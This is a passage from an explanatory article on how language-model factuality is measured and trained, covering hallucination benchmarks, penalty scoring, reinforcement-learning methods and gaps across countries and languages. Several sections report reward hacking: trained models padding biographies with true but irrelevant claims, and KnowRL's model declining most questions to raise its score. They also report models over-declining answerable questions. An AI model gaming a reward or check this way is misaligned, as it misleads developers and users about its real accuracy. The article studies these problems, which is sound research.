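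A low hallucination rate may only mean that a model rarely answers. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%. MiniCPM5-1B, which is even smaller, had the lowest rate on the old version, at 1%. A developer could get a similarly low rate by training a model to refuse more often.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose Fable gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. If it then learns the answer to one of the nine, its wrong answers stay at 12 but the questions it didn't get right fall from 21 to 20, so its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60%. The company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. The extra right answer adds 0.10 points for accuracy and subtracts 0.14 for the higher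 hallucination rate, so Fable's index falls slightly. The net score doesn't have this flaw and would rise by one point.

Artificial Analysis publishes some of the new questions and keeps the rest private. When version 1.1 came out, net scores on the two groups differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models. If a model later does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer may have trained it on them.

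### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace errors such as wrong birthdays to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. No pattern connects people's names with their birthdays, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. The researchers prove a lower limit on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that fits the data well should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

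Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. Their argument for why this often fails runs as follows:

1. Most influential benchmarks give one point for a right answer, and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know".
2. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining.
3. So a model gets the best expected score by answering every question.
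4. Developers train and select models to do well on these benchmarks.
5. Models therefore learn to guess when they are unsure, and to present the guess as fact.
6. A few separate hallucination tests can't correct this while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

A review of ten popular benchmarks supports the first premise. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. The second and third steps are arithmetic, since a guess that is right with probability $q$ earns $q$ points on average and declining to answer earns none.

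The fourth and fifth steps, which are claims about how companies train models, are harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues don't report training the same model under two scoring rules. The results on SimpleQA Verified only partly fit the argument. Claude Opus 4 was right as often as GPT-5 when it answered but came seventh of thirteen models, so its caution lowered its rank. But Anthropic released a model that declined 64.5% of the questions, which suggests that developers can resist the incentive.

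### The penalty rule

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers and telling the model how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $k$ points, and declining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, its expected score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)k$$

This is above zero when $q > k/(1+k)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, set $k/(1+k) = t$ and solve for the penalty:

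$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty for a 50% threshold is 1 point, which is the rule in AA-Omniscience. The penalty is 3 points for 75% (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3) and 9 for 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess.

The ranking also depends on the size of the penalty, $k$. Model A scores $50 - 40k$ and model B scores $40 - 10k$, so A ranks higher if the penalty is below 1/3 (a threshold of 25%) and B ranks higher if it is between 1/3 and 4. Above 4 (a threshold of 80%), both score below zero and rank below a model that declines every question.

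### Objections to penalising wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does, which differs from one use to another. Any particular penalty could therefore be called arbitrary, and a benchmark designer could pick one that suits a favoured model. To address this, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the instructions and testing several thresholds. A single model can then do best at all of them by answering when its confidence is above the stated threshold and abstaining otherwise. Models A and B each gave one fixed set of answers, so neither could adapt to different thresholds.

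This reply assumes that models can judge their own confidence and act on it. DeepSeek-V3 did not do this when it made up birthdays. The instructions on AA-Omniscience favour declining, yet Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both have a hallucination rate of 50%. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can follow a confidence threshold. Gemini 4 Argon, with a rate of 4%, shows that a model can hold back most of its wrong answers and still get nearly half the questions right. This result does not show that the model could adjust to a different threshold on request.

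Another view is that a test of knowledge should measure only knowledge. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes how this research group runs Google's benchmark of the same name. Models had declined to answer anywhere from 2% of questions (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 82% (Claude Haiku 4.5), so a low score could mean either ignorance or caution. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has told models that the test is "a guessing game" with no penalty for mistakes, and has reported plain accuracy. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to below 1%.

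Epoch AI's approach makes the scores easier to compare, but they no longer show what a model does when a user simply asks a question. They also don't show whether it declines some kinds of question more often than others, such as those about women or about men. The approach is still compatible with the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, who allow a threshold of zero if the instructions ask for a best guess. They object to tests that reward guessing without stating this in the instructions.

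Guessing can also be useful. Artificial Analysis argues in its launch announcement that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are worthwhile in other work, such as writing new features for a program. Kalai and colleagues would include confidence targets even in SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. The case for penalizing errors is stronger when they are hard to notice, as with a made-up birthday, than when a programmer can find them by running tests.

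Finally, three grades are too few to capture how people express doubt. The grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified include an example question about the names of Barack Obama's children. A reply that gives the right names with a note of uncertainty counts as correct, while one that says a child may be named James and advises the reader to check counts as incorrect. A confident "James" would get the same grade as the hedged one, even though it gives the reader no warning. Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are an incomplete set of categories, but defend them as better than right and wrong alone.

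### From one answer to a whole text

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* leaves open whether progress on short questions carries over to long answers. The experiment by Islam and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it does, since small models often got a fact right when asked about it separately but got the same fact wrong in a longer reply.

The FACTS results suggest the same for larger models. Of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, o3 came fourth on short questions from memory and fourteenth on long answers based on a document. GPT-5 mini came fourteenth on the short questions and seventh on the long answers. Besides answer length, the tests differ in what they measure, which is memory in the first and faithfulness to a text in the second. But someone who used short-question scores to choose a model for summarising reports could easily choose a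 poor one.

The questions in AA-Omniscience are also meant to be ones that only an expert could answer, while a model writing a biography can fill it with well-known facts. So Gemini 4 Argon's 48% accuracy doesn't mean that half of what it writes is false.

A model's tendency to decline short questions also may not carry over to longer text. If a model declines to say where Marie Curie died, its net score stays the same, but the refusal doesn't show whether its biography of her would omit the place or wrongly give it as Paris.

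## Training models to raise a factuality score

Developers can use a checker's score to grade a finished model, but they can also train a model to raise that score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program gives each answer a number called a reward. Training then makes answers like those with high rewards more likely. If the reward is factual precision, the model should learn to write fewer false claims.

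Training of this kind also tests the score, because it reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward, whether or not the developer intended it. A model can raise its precision by leaving out claims that are probably false, but also by writing one safe sentence or adding true facts that nobody asked for. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a higher reward without getting better at the intended task. Jiang and colleagues padded biographies on purpose to test their Core filter, but a model rewarded for precision might start padding without being told to.

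### Learning from the answers that score well

Lin, Gao and colleagues worried that ordinary training makes models less accurate. In *FLAME* (2024), they trained a large Llama 2 model to give answers that a judge rated more helpful. Its biographies then averaged 24.6 correct facts, up from 21.1, but wrong facts rose from 26.8 to 35.0.

FLAME, a method from Lin and colleagues, adds a second set of examples. The model writes four answers to a factual prompt, a checker computes the precision of each, and training teaches the model to prefer the most precise answer to the least precise. They reported a FActScore of 47.9% on biographies, compared with 42.3% after ordinary training. A GPT-4 judge preferred FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time, so the training did not seem to make answers less helpful.

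The model learns from its own answers because training on more accurate text from elsewhere can make it less accurate. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues trained a smaller Llama 2 model to prefer biographies written with the help of retrieved documents. Although these biographies were more accurate than the model's own, its FActScore fell to 23.5%. When it was trained on its own best biographies instead, it scored 41.6%. The score probably fell because imitating facts the model hadn't already learned taught it to make claims that its earlier training didn't support.

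*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) rewarded quantity as well as precision. It labelled an answer as good if its F1@100 was above 75%, and a sentence as good if the evidence supported every claim in it. The F1@100 of a small Gemma model rose from 61.7% to 86.5%. Precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, while the number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135. If precision had not changed, the extra claims would still have raised F1@100 to about 87%, so nearly all of the gain came from making more claims.

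### A reward with three parts

Other methods had the opposite problem. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that factuality training often raised precision but lowered recall and made models too cautious. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to prevent both short answers and irrelevant ones. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

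Their reward uses VeriScore to count the verifiable claims in an answer, $N$, and the supported ones, $S$:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{S}{N+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J$$

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. $J$ is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control the importance of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. Training requires computing many rewards, so Chen and colleagues ran VeriScore's steps in parallel, which cut the scoring time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds.

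The trained model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, tested on six sets of prompts. The table gives averages for different versions of the reward. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
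| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision ranked lowest in GPT-4o's preferences. Chen and colleagues found that it had inflated its score with true but general statements that had little to do with the question, which is reward hacking. On precision and claim counts alone, it would have looked like the best model in the table.

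The main model was trained for precision and relevance, with $\lambda$ set to zero. Its precision was 23.1 points higher than the untrained model's, and it made 23% more supported claims. The precision term still gives some credit for length, since an answer with one claim earns 1/2 if the claim is supported, and an answer with nine claims earns 9/10 if all of them are.

The relevance term does little to discourage padding because its weight, $\mu$, is only 0.1. The Curie biography scores 6/8, or 0.75, on the first term. Adding 14 trivial true claims raises that to 20/22, or 0.91. This gain of 0.16 is larger than any penalty the judge can impose through the relevance term.

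Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results because of the cost. They ran VeriScore with different models in training and in the final test, which makes it less likely that the trained model had only learned the quirks of one verifier. But both versions extract and check claims in the same way.

### Rewards for short answers

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained reasoning models on questions with known answers. A correct answer earns 2 points, declining earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. The model also gets up to 1 point for the share of supported facts in its reasoning, and 1 point for using the right format.

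If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the points for its answer average $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$. Declining earns 1, so it pays to decline whenever $p$ is below 2/3. On 300 SimpleQA questions, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters changed as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 78.0% | 57.7% |
| Declined | 20.3% | 40.7% |
| Correct | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The model got five questions right both before and after training. It gave fewer wrong answers, which helps anyone who might have believed them, but it didn't recall any more facts. The fact checking contributed little to the improvement. The share of wrong answers was 60.7% when training gave no points for supported facts, and 80.7% when it gave those points but none for the final answer.

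*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first estimates what a model knows by asking it each question six times. It records whether any answer is right and whether the answers agree in meaning, then describes the result in words in the prompt. The reward depends on this description and on whether the new answer is correct. The paper reports that a Llama 3 model trained this way correctly answered 74.3% of the questions it knew, averaged over three question sets. The reference answers used in training were only a few words long, so the result may not carry over to longer answers such as biographies.

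### Five methods on one model

These results are hard to compare because the five methods used different models, prompts and scores. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce each method in its original set-up, then applied all five to the same model.

None of the published results held up in full. The table compares the main ones.

| Method | Published result | Result of the reproduction |
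|---|---|---|
| FLAME | FActScore 5.6 points above ordinary training; judge prefers it 51.2% of the time | 2.6 points above; 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained Gemma model | F1@100 up 24.8 points | Down 2.6 points |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on attempted questions up from 1.9% to 4.6% | Up from 2.0% to 5.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | Biography precision up 21.2 points | Up 1.1 points |
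| FAITH, without its final search step | Accuracy on known questions up 1.2 points | Up 0.3 points |

Differences in training explain some of the gaps. Amatya and colleagues had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models, and they gave Chen and colleagues' method about a tenth of its original training. They also retrained FactAlign without the general examples used by Huang and Chen, who had also found no gain when they left those examples out. The FactAlign model that Huang and Chen released did beat the model it was trained from, by 2.7 points.

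KnowRL's accuracy result was reproduced, but it excludes questions the model declined to answer. The released model declined 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

To compare the methods on a common test, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each one. The test consisted of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, all 817 from TruthfulQA, 495 requests for biographies and 253 general prompts that call for facts. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore checked the long ones against web search results.

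| Model | Supported claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Precision, general prompts | TruthfulQA correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 35.1% | 61.8% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 62.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 10.1 | 34.2% | 62.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 10.1% | 17.0% |

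None of the increases in the table is statistically significant. When Amatya and colleagues stopped crediting irrelevant claims, two methods did score significantly higher than the untrained model on biographies. FAITH's precision was 37.2%, compared with 28.3%, but its biographies averaged three words in length. Chen and colleagues' method had an F1@20 of 34.2%, compared with 32.5%, but the difference was no longer significant when $K$ was 23 instead of 20.

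### True claims about something else

Amatya and colleagues requested a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez from the first model they trained with Chen and colleagues' method. The answer stated that the model might have no information about him, then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. It scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision term. A request for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin produced a description of the Shaolin Temple in China, which scored 0.84.

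That first run left out the relevance term, but a second run that included it behaved much the same. About 36% of the second model's biographies contained at least one true but irrelevant claim, and its reward tended to rise with the number of such claims.

This shows that filler raises the reward, but not that training caused the filler. The methods that wrote long answers included filler in 36% to 46% of biographies, and Chen and colleagues' method was at the bottom of that range. The average reward also barely moved during the first run, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the model had little chance to exploit it. Chen and colleagues' own table is better evidence of reward hacking, because in it precision rose sharply while GPT-4o's preference fell.

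### What the comparison leaves open

Amatya and colleagues tested one small model, trained it once with each method, and used smaller budgets than the original studies. They trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights, whereas Chen and colleagues updated all of their model's weights. The reproduction also ran for 400 steps, compared with roughly 3,700 in the original. The lack of a gain in the reproduction therefore doesn't refute the 23-point gain that Chen and colleagues reported.

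The shorter training can't be the whole explanation, though. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues' method trains the model to imitate 3,000 example answers. This first stage raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5% in their study. Amatya and colleagues used the released examples and got 35.3%, almost exactly what the untrained model scored in their own tests. This difference appears before the shortened stage begins, so it must have another cause, such as the use of adapters or a different verifier.

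### Changing the instrument

Amatya and colleagues also rescored existing answers with one part of the measurement changed. The table shows what happened to the untrained model.

| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Stop crediting irrelevant claims in biographies | 35.1% precision | 28.3% |
| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article, not the web | 35.1% precision | 14.0% |
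| Raise $K$ from 5 to 29 for biographies | 44.2% F1@K | 33.1% |
| Grade TruthfulQA with gpt-oss-120b, not GPT-4o | 41.6% correct | 46.6% |

Except for FAITH, whose biographies were three words long, no trained model gained as much on any test as the smallest of these shifts. Some lost more than that. For example, the model trained with Chen and colleagues' method lost 18.5 points on TruthfulQA.

Both values of $K$ are median claim counts. The value of 5 came from a group of models that included five versions of FAITH, and the value of 29 came from scoring one model alone.

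Switching the evidence from web search to Wikipedia affected some models more than others. Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. With Wikipedia as the evidence, Chen and colleagues' method went from scoring slightly below the untrained model to scoring significantly above it. The finding that no method gave a substantial gain therefore depends partly on the choice of evidence.

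When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice, unchanged, on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A scoring rule can affect results more than this variation does. VeriScore gives a precision of zero to an answer with no verifiable claims, and leaving out such answers would raise FAITH's precision on general prompts from 10% to 78%.

### The audit of 300 claims

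To find out how often VeriScore was right, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models. They worked separately and didn't see VeriScore's verdicts. For each claim they read up to ten search results and chose "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell from evidence". Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

With "cannot tell" counted as "not supported", the annotators agreed on 78% of the claims they had both labelled for web support, which left 203 claims with an agreed label. VeriScore's verdict matched that label for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The annotators had therefore found support in the search results for about a third of the rejected claims.

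This suggests that VeriScore's precision is too low. Suppose it accepts 35 of 100 claims, close to the untrained model's result on biographies. About 34 of these are supported (97% of 35), and so are about 23 of the 65 it rejects (35% of 65):

$$0.35 \times 0.97 + 0.65 \times 0.35 \approx 0.57$$

The corrected precision is 57%, which is 22 points higher than the measured one. It is only a rough figure, for several reasons:

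- The sample was balanced. It had about as many irrelevant claims as relevant ones, and a third came from general prompts. Ordinary biographies have a different mix, and VeriScore may make different errors on it.
- The calculation uses only claims on which the annotators agreed. The rest were probably harder, and nobody settled them.
- "Cannot tell" counted as unsupported. The 57% therefore estimates how many claims the search results support, and more may be true.
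- The sample was small. The published rates imply that VeriScore had rejected about 80 of the 203 claims. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 50% to 63% for the corrected precision.

The correction also can't show which training method is best, because it pools errors across all six models. Fifty claims per model are too few to estimate a separate error rate for each.

The relevance filter had a similar fault. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The 35.1% in the previous table should therefore have fallen by less than it did.

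### What a higher score means

If a model's precision rises after training, the checker accepts a larger share of the model's claims. The model may be making fewer false claims, but it may also be writing less, declining more questions or writing about easier subjects. Claim counts, the share of declined questions and a test of relevance help distinguish these explanations. They show that FactAlign's gain came mostly from longer answers and KnowRL's from declining questions.

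Chen and colleagues' published result holds up best against these checks. After training, their main model made half as many unsupported claims and more supported ones, and its answers did slightly better in comparisons judged by GPT-4o. The untrained model's answer to a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York included the invented claim that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model's answer contained no such invention. To confirm the improvement, people would need to check claims from both models without knowing which model each claim came from.

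A model's text can also improve while its factuality score stays flat or falls. If the model learns to add true details that the checker wrongly rejects, its measured precision falls even though its text is more informative. Using these verdicts as a reward would teach the model to leave those details out. *FARCA* (2026) identifies such unreliable verdicts, and the difficulty of crediting the right part of an answer, as main obstacles to factuality training. The checker is most likely to wrongly reject details that are hard to find on the web, so a model could raise its score by saying less about people and events with little coverage.

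## Which facts a benchmark asks about

A benchmark's coverage is the range of facts that its questions or prompts sample. A score of 80% extends to other facts only if the sample represents them. For example, most benchmarks include few people who are rarely written about online, so a model that learns to say less about such people may score no lower.

### How benchmark makers choose facts

Many benchmarks start from Wikipedia. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, had annotators write 9,045 questions from Wikipedia tables about popular subjects. Each answer is a list, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a choreography award. North American content was the source of 78% of the questions.

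Comparing languages can narrow a sample further. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, wanted biographies of the same people in 19 languages, so they chose people with a Wikipedia page in all 19. The resulting 485 people were heavily skewed towards American citizens and English speakers.

TriviaQA takes its questions from quizzes, which favour subjects that players are likely to have heard of. Language models can write questions in bulk, but usually from documents that somebody selected. For AA-Omniscience, those documents came largely from English-speaking countries. For *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark about events since 2015, DeepSeek-V3 wrote questions from the news articles cited in Wikipedia's yearly lists of notable events. This produced 4,242 questions about the United Kingdom and 248 about Nigeria, which has more than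 three times as many people.

Grading also limits which facts a benchmark can cover. A short-answer question needs an undisputed answer, which favours dates, names and numbers. "When did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" is much easier to grade than "Why did her work matter to medicine?", so benchmarks contain many more questions like the first.

### How an average hides a gap

An overall score is the average of the scores for each group of questions, weighted by the size of the group. If group $g$ supplies a share $w_g$ of the questions and the model gets a share $s_g$ of them right, the overall score is

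$$S = \sum_g w_g s_g$$

Suppose one group supplies 5% of a benchmark's questions, and a model gets 60% of those right and 80% of the rest. Its overall score is $0.95 \times 80 + 0.05 \times 60 = 79\%$. The 20-point gap lowers the total by one point. If the model got every question in the small group wrong, it would still score 76%.

Models did worst on the African and Asian content in ListQA, but Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran point out that these regions barely affect the total because North America dominates it.

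The mix of facts in a benchmark can also lower a model's total score. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on questions in English about all 54 African countries.

| Type of fact | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 689 | 95.8% |
| Politics | 642 | 97.7% |
| Official statistics | 5,358 | 26.0% |
| All | 6,689 | 40.1% |

If the three types counted equally, the total would be 73%. On a benchmark with only culture and politics, the model would score 97%, and a reader might conclude that it knows Africa very well.

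### How many questions it takes to find a gap

The obvious remedy is to report each group separately, but small groups give imprecise scores. Suppose the true accuracies in two groups are $p_1$ and $p_2$. The number of questions needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. For accuracies of 80% and 75%,

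$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16+0.1875)}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}090$$

A gap between 80% and 60% takes only about 80 questions per group, because the number needed falls with the square of the gap.

If one group is much larger than the other, the smaller one needs fewer than 1,090 questions. A group that makes up 5% of the benchmark needs about 615, but the whole benchmark then needs about 12,300. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a 5% group has 50. If the model gets about 75% of those right, the margin of error is plus or minus 12 points.

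Few benchmarks are large enough. TiEBe has more than 23,000 questions, including translations, but only three of its 22 countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and Indonesia) have 1,090 or more in English. Papua New Guinea has 59. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but questions drawn from the same article are not.

### Gaps between countries

The gaps that researchers have measured between countries range from almost nothing to 40 points, depending on the facts they asked about.

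In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for biographies of the people who led each country in 2015. In English, GPT-4's factual precision was 63.2% for leaders from the Americas and 60.7% for those from Africa. Presidents and prime ministers are well documented almost everywhere, so one would expect the gap to be small.

The gaps were much wider for news events. Almeida and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 or earlier. On events before 2023, which all the models could have seen in training, accuracy was at least 20 points lower for nine countries than for the United States, and the largest gap was 40 points. Average accuracy rose with a country's GDP (a rank correlation of 0.73), while population made little difference. *BRoverbs* (2025) reports that error rates on WorldBench, an older benchmark of economic and social statistics, were also notably higher for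 lower-income countries, particularly in Sub-Saharan Africa.

Afolabi and colleagues asked the same 100 questions about each of Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, using official figures on subjects such as fertility and health. In English, eight models averaged 20% correct on Nigeria, 49% on the United Kingdom and 50% on the United States. No model got more than 31% of the Nigerian questions right in any language, though the three strongest scored between 66% and 79% on the other two countries.

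Of the 100 questions about Nigeria, 81 draw on a single survey report, so a model that had memorised that report could answer most of them. About 36 independent questions per country would be enough to detect a gap of 30 points, but these 81 are not independent. The result is therefore strong evidence about the kind of fact in that report, but only weak evidence about other Nigerian facts.

Afolabi and colleagues suspect that models miss these figures because the figures appear in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. But British and American statistics also appear in official tables, so this would explain the gap between countries only if news articles and other websites repeat British and American figures more often than Nigerian ones.

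Part of a measured gap may come from the checker. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that language models acting as fact-checkers were on average 29.5% more accurate for the Global North than for the Global South. A grader given a reference answer is less prone to this error than a checker that has to find its own evidence.

### Gaps between languages

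A wrong answer to a question in Yorùbá about Nigeria could mean that the model lacks the fact or that it handles Yorùbá badly. Afolabi and colleagues also varied the language of the question to separate these two causes. The table gives the average accuracy of the eight models.

| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
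| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

They conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language. This holds for questions about Nigeria, where asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowers the score by 9 points, while the gap between the two countries in English is 30 points. But for questions about the United States, asking in Yorùbá lowers the score by 24 points, which is more than the 16-point gap between the countries in Yorùbá.

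The models knew some of the facts they missed in Yorùbá, since they got 20% right when asked in English and 11% when asked in Yorùbá. Afolabi and colleagues infer that a model that fails in Yorùbá doesn't know the fact, because accuracy on Nigeria rose by only 1.9 points when the models answered Yorùbá questions in English. That result doesn't support the inference, because the models could still have misunderstood the questions.

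For longer texts, the size of the gap also depends on the source used to check them. Chataigner and colleagues had six open models write biographies and scored them with a version of FActScore. They checked each biography twice, first in translation against English Wikipedia and then against Wikipedia in the biography's own language.

| Languages | Precision, English Wikipedia | Precision, same-language Wikipedia | Claims per biography (translated) |
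|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 70.3% | 82 |
| Five with much web text, such as French and Japanese | 69.3% | 58.5% | 73 |
| Eight with less, such as Turkish and Hindi | 61.3% | 47.8% | 59 |
| Five with little, such as Tamil and Swahili | 47.6% | 44.4% | 34 |

The second group trails English by 2.5 points against one reference and almost 12 against the other. One likely reason is that articles in other languages tend to be shorter. Shafayat and colleagues found that the error in the score grew as the reference article got shorter, and almost disappeared when they combined articles from all eight of their non-English languages. The small model that Chataigner and colleagues used as a verifier may also be worse at reading those languages. Biographies in the last group also contained fewer than half as many claims as those in English, a loss that precision does not measure.

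All of these results are about internationally famous people, so they don't show how well a model writes in Swahili about a Tanzanian singer with no page in Polish.

### When the questions are broken

Many developers extend a benchmark to a new language by machine-translating its questions. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) audited 12 Icelandic benchmarks. Three of the researchers read samples of up to 250 items and labelled each item valid, flawed or severely flawed.

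None of the sampled items from the machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were valid. In two translations of ARC, a set of American school science questions, 20% and 55% of the items were valid. Fewer than half the items were valid in a question set that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from Wikipedia. WinoGrande, translated and adapted by people, had no severely flawed items.

Some translation errors make a question impossible to answer as intended. One translation of ARC turned Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson". Belebele's developers say they used only human translators, but in the Icelandic version the correct answer to one question, the country Turkey, was translated as the word for the bird.

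Errors like these can make a model seem weaker in one language when it is equally good in both. In the worse Icelandic translation of ARC, 37% of the items were severely flawed. If a model got 90% of sound questions right in both languages, but only 50% of the severely flawed ones, its Icelandic score would be $0.63 \times 90 + 0.37 \times 50 \approx 75\%$, which looks like a 15-point weakness in Icelandic.

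The 50% figure is invented, and Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure how the flaws change models' scores. Their labels also combine factual errors with clumsy wording, which a model can often understand anyway. The three annotators knew which benchmarks were machine-made and agreed poorly on some of them, although none found a valid item in the HellaSwag sample.

Even a perfect translation of a benchmark covers the same facts as the original. One ARC question is about why Nevada gets so little rain, and an Icelandic version of it doesn't test a model on facts about Iceland.

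### Asking for everything a model knows

Giordano and Razniewski (2026) object in *Beyond Questions* that fixed questions can reveal only what their designers thought to ask about. Their benchmark, BeQu, gives a model the name of a person, place or thing and asks for every fact the model knows about it. The model replies with short three-part statements, such as "Marie Curie – birthplace – Warsaw".

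For each of 10,000 subjects, Giordano and Razniewski collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. A language model extracted about 110 reference facts per subject from the article and search snippets. To measure precision, a judge compares the tested model's statements with the ten most relevant passages. To measure recall, the judge checks which reference facts appear among those statements.

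They tested 20 models on 500 of the subjects, but did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Gemini 3 Flash had the best F1 score, with a precision of 64.0% and a recall of 34.9%. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 92.8%, but a recall of only 8.9%.

This method can expose errors that question writers are unlikely to anticipate. In a trial run, GPT-5.4 said that Bruce Goff designed the Donald L. Conner House and that it is in Norman, Oklahoma. The reference contradicted both claims. Someone writing a question about the house would probably have asked who designed it, but few would have thought to ask which town it was in.

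A benchmark's designers choose its subjects. Giordano and Razniewski drew Wikipedia titles at random, which excluded anyone without a Wikipedia article. They then dropped short articles, subjects with fewer than ten entries in the database Wikidata, and any that a language model rated as unsuitable.

Within that sample, scores were higher for the best-documented 5% of subjects than for the rest. GPT-5.4's recall was 24% for the least documented group and 39% for the most documented, while its precision rose only from 76% to 79%. In the FActScore study, ChatGPT's precision dropped far more on obscure subjects. The difference may be partly due to BeQu's prompt, which tells models to list fewer facts about obscure subjects and none about unknown ones.

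The reference still determines which facts count. Twenty web pages contained about 41% of the information in 200, so a recall score based on those twenty gives a model no credit for facts found only in the other 180. When Giordano and Razniewski gave the judge their own reference facts to verify, it accepted 91.5% of those from Wikipedia but only 56.2% of those from the web. Some of the web facts were irrelevant or badly extracted, but for others, the search had missed the right passage. A true statement about someone with a short Wikipedia article may therefore be more likely to be rejected.

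Low recall can also result more from a model declining to answer than from missing knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects on its low reasoning setting and for 15 on its high setting, and its recall rose from 17% to 31%. In a separate test with 100 subjects in each of ten categories, all three models tested had their lowest F1 score on people. GPT-5.4 gave no facts for 32 of the 100 people, which Giordano and Razniewski suggest may be a side effect of safety training. They report one score for all people, so the result doesn't show whether the model gave no facts more often for women or for men.

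## Facts about women and men

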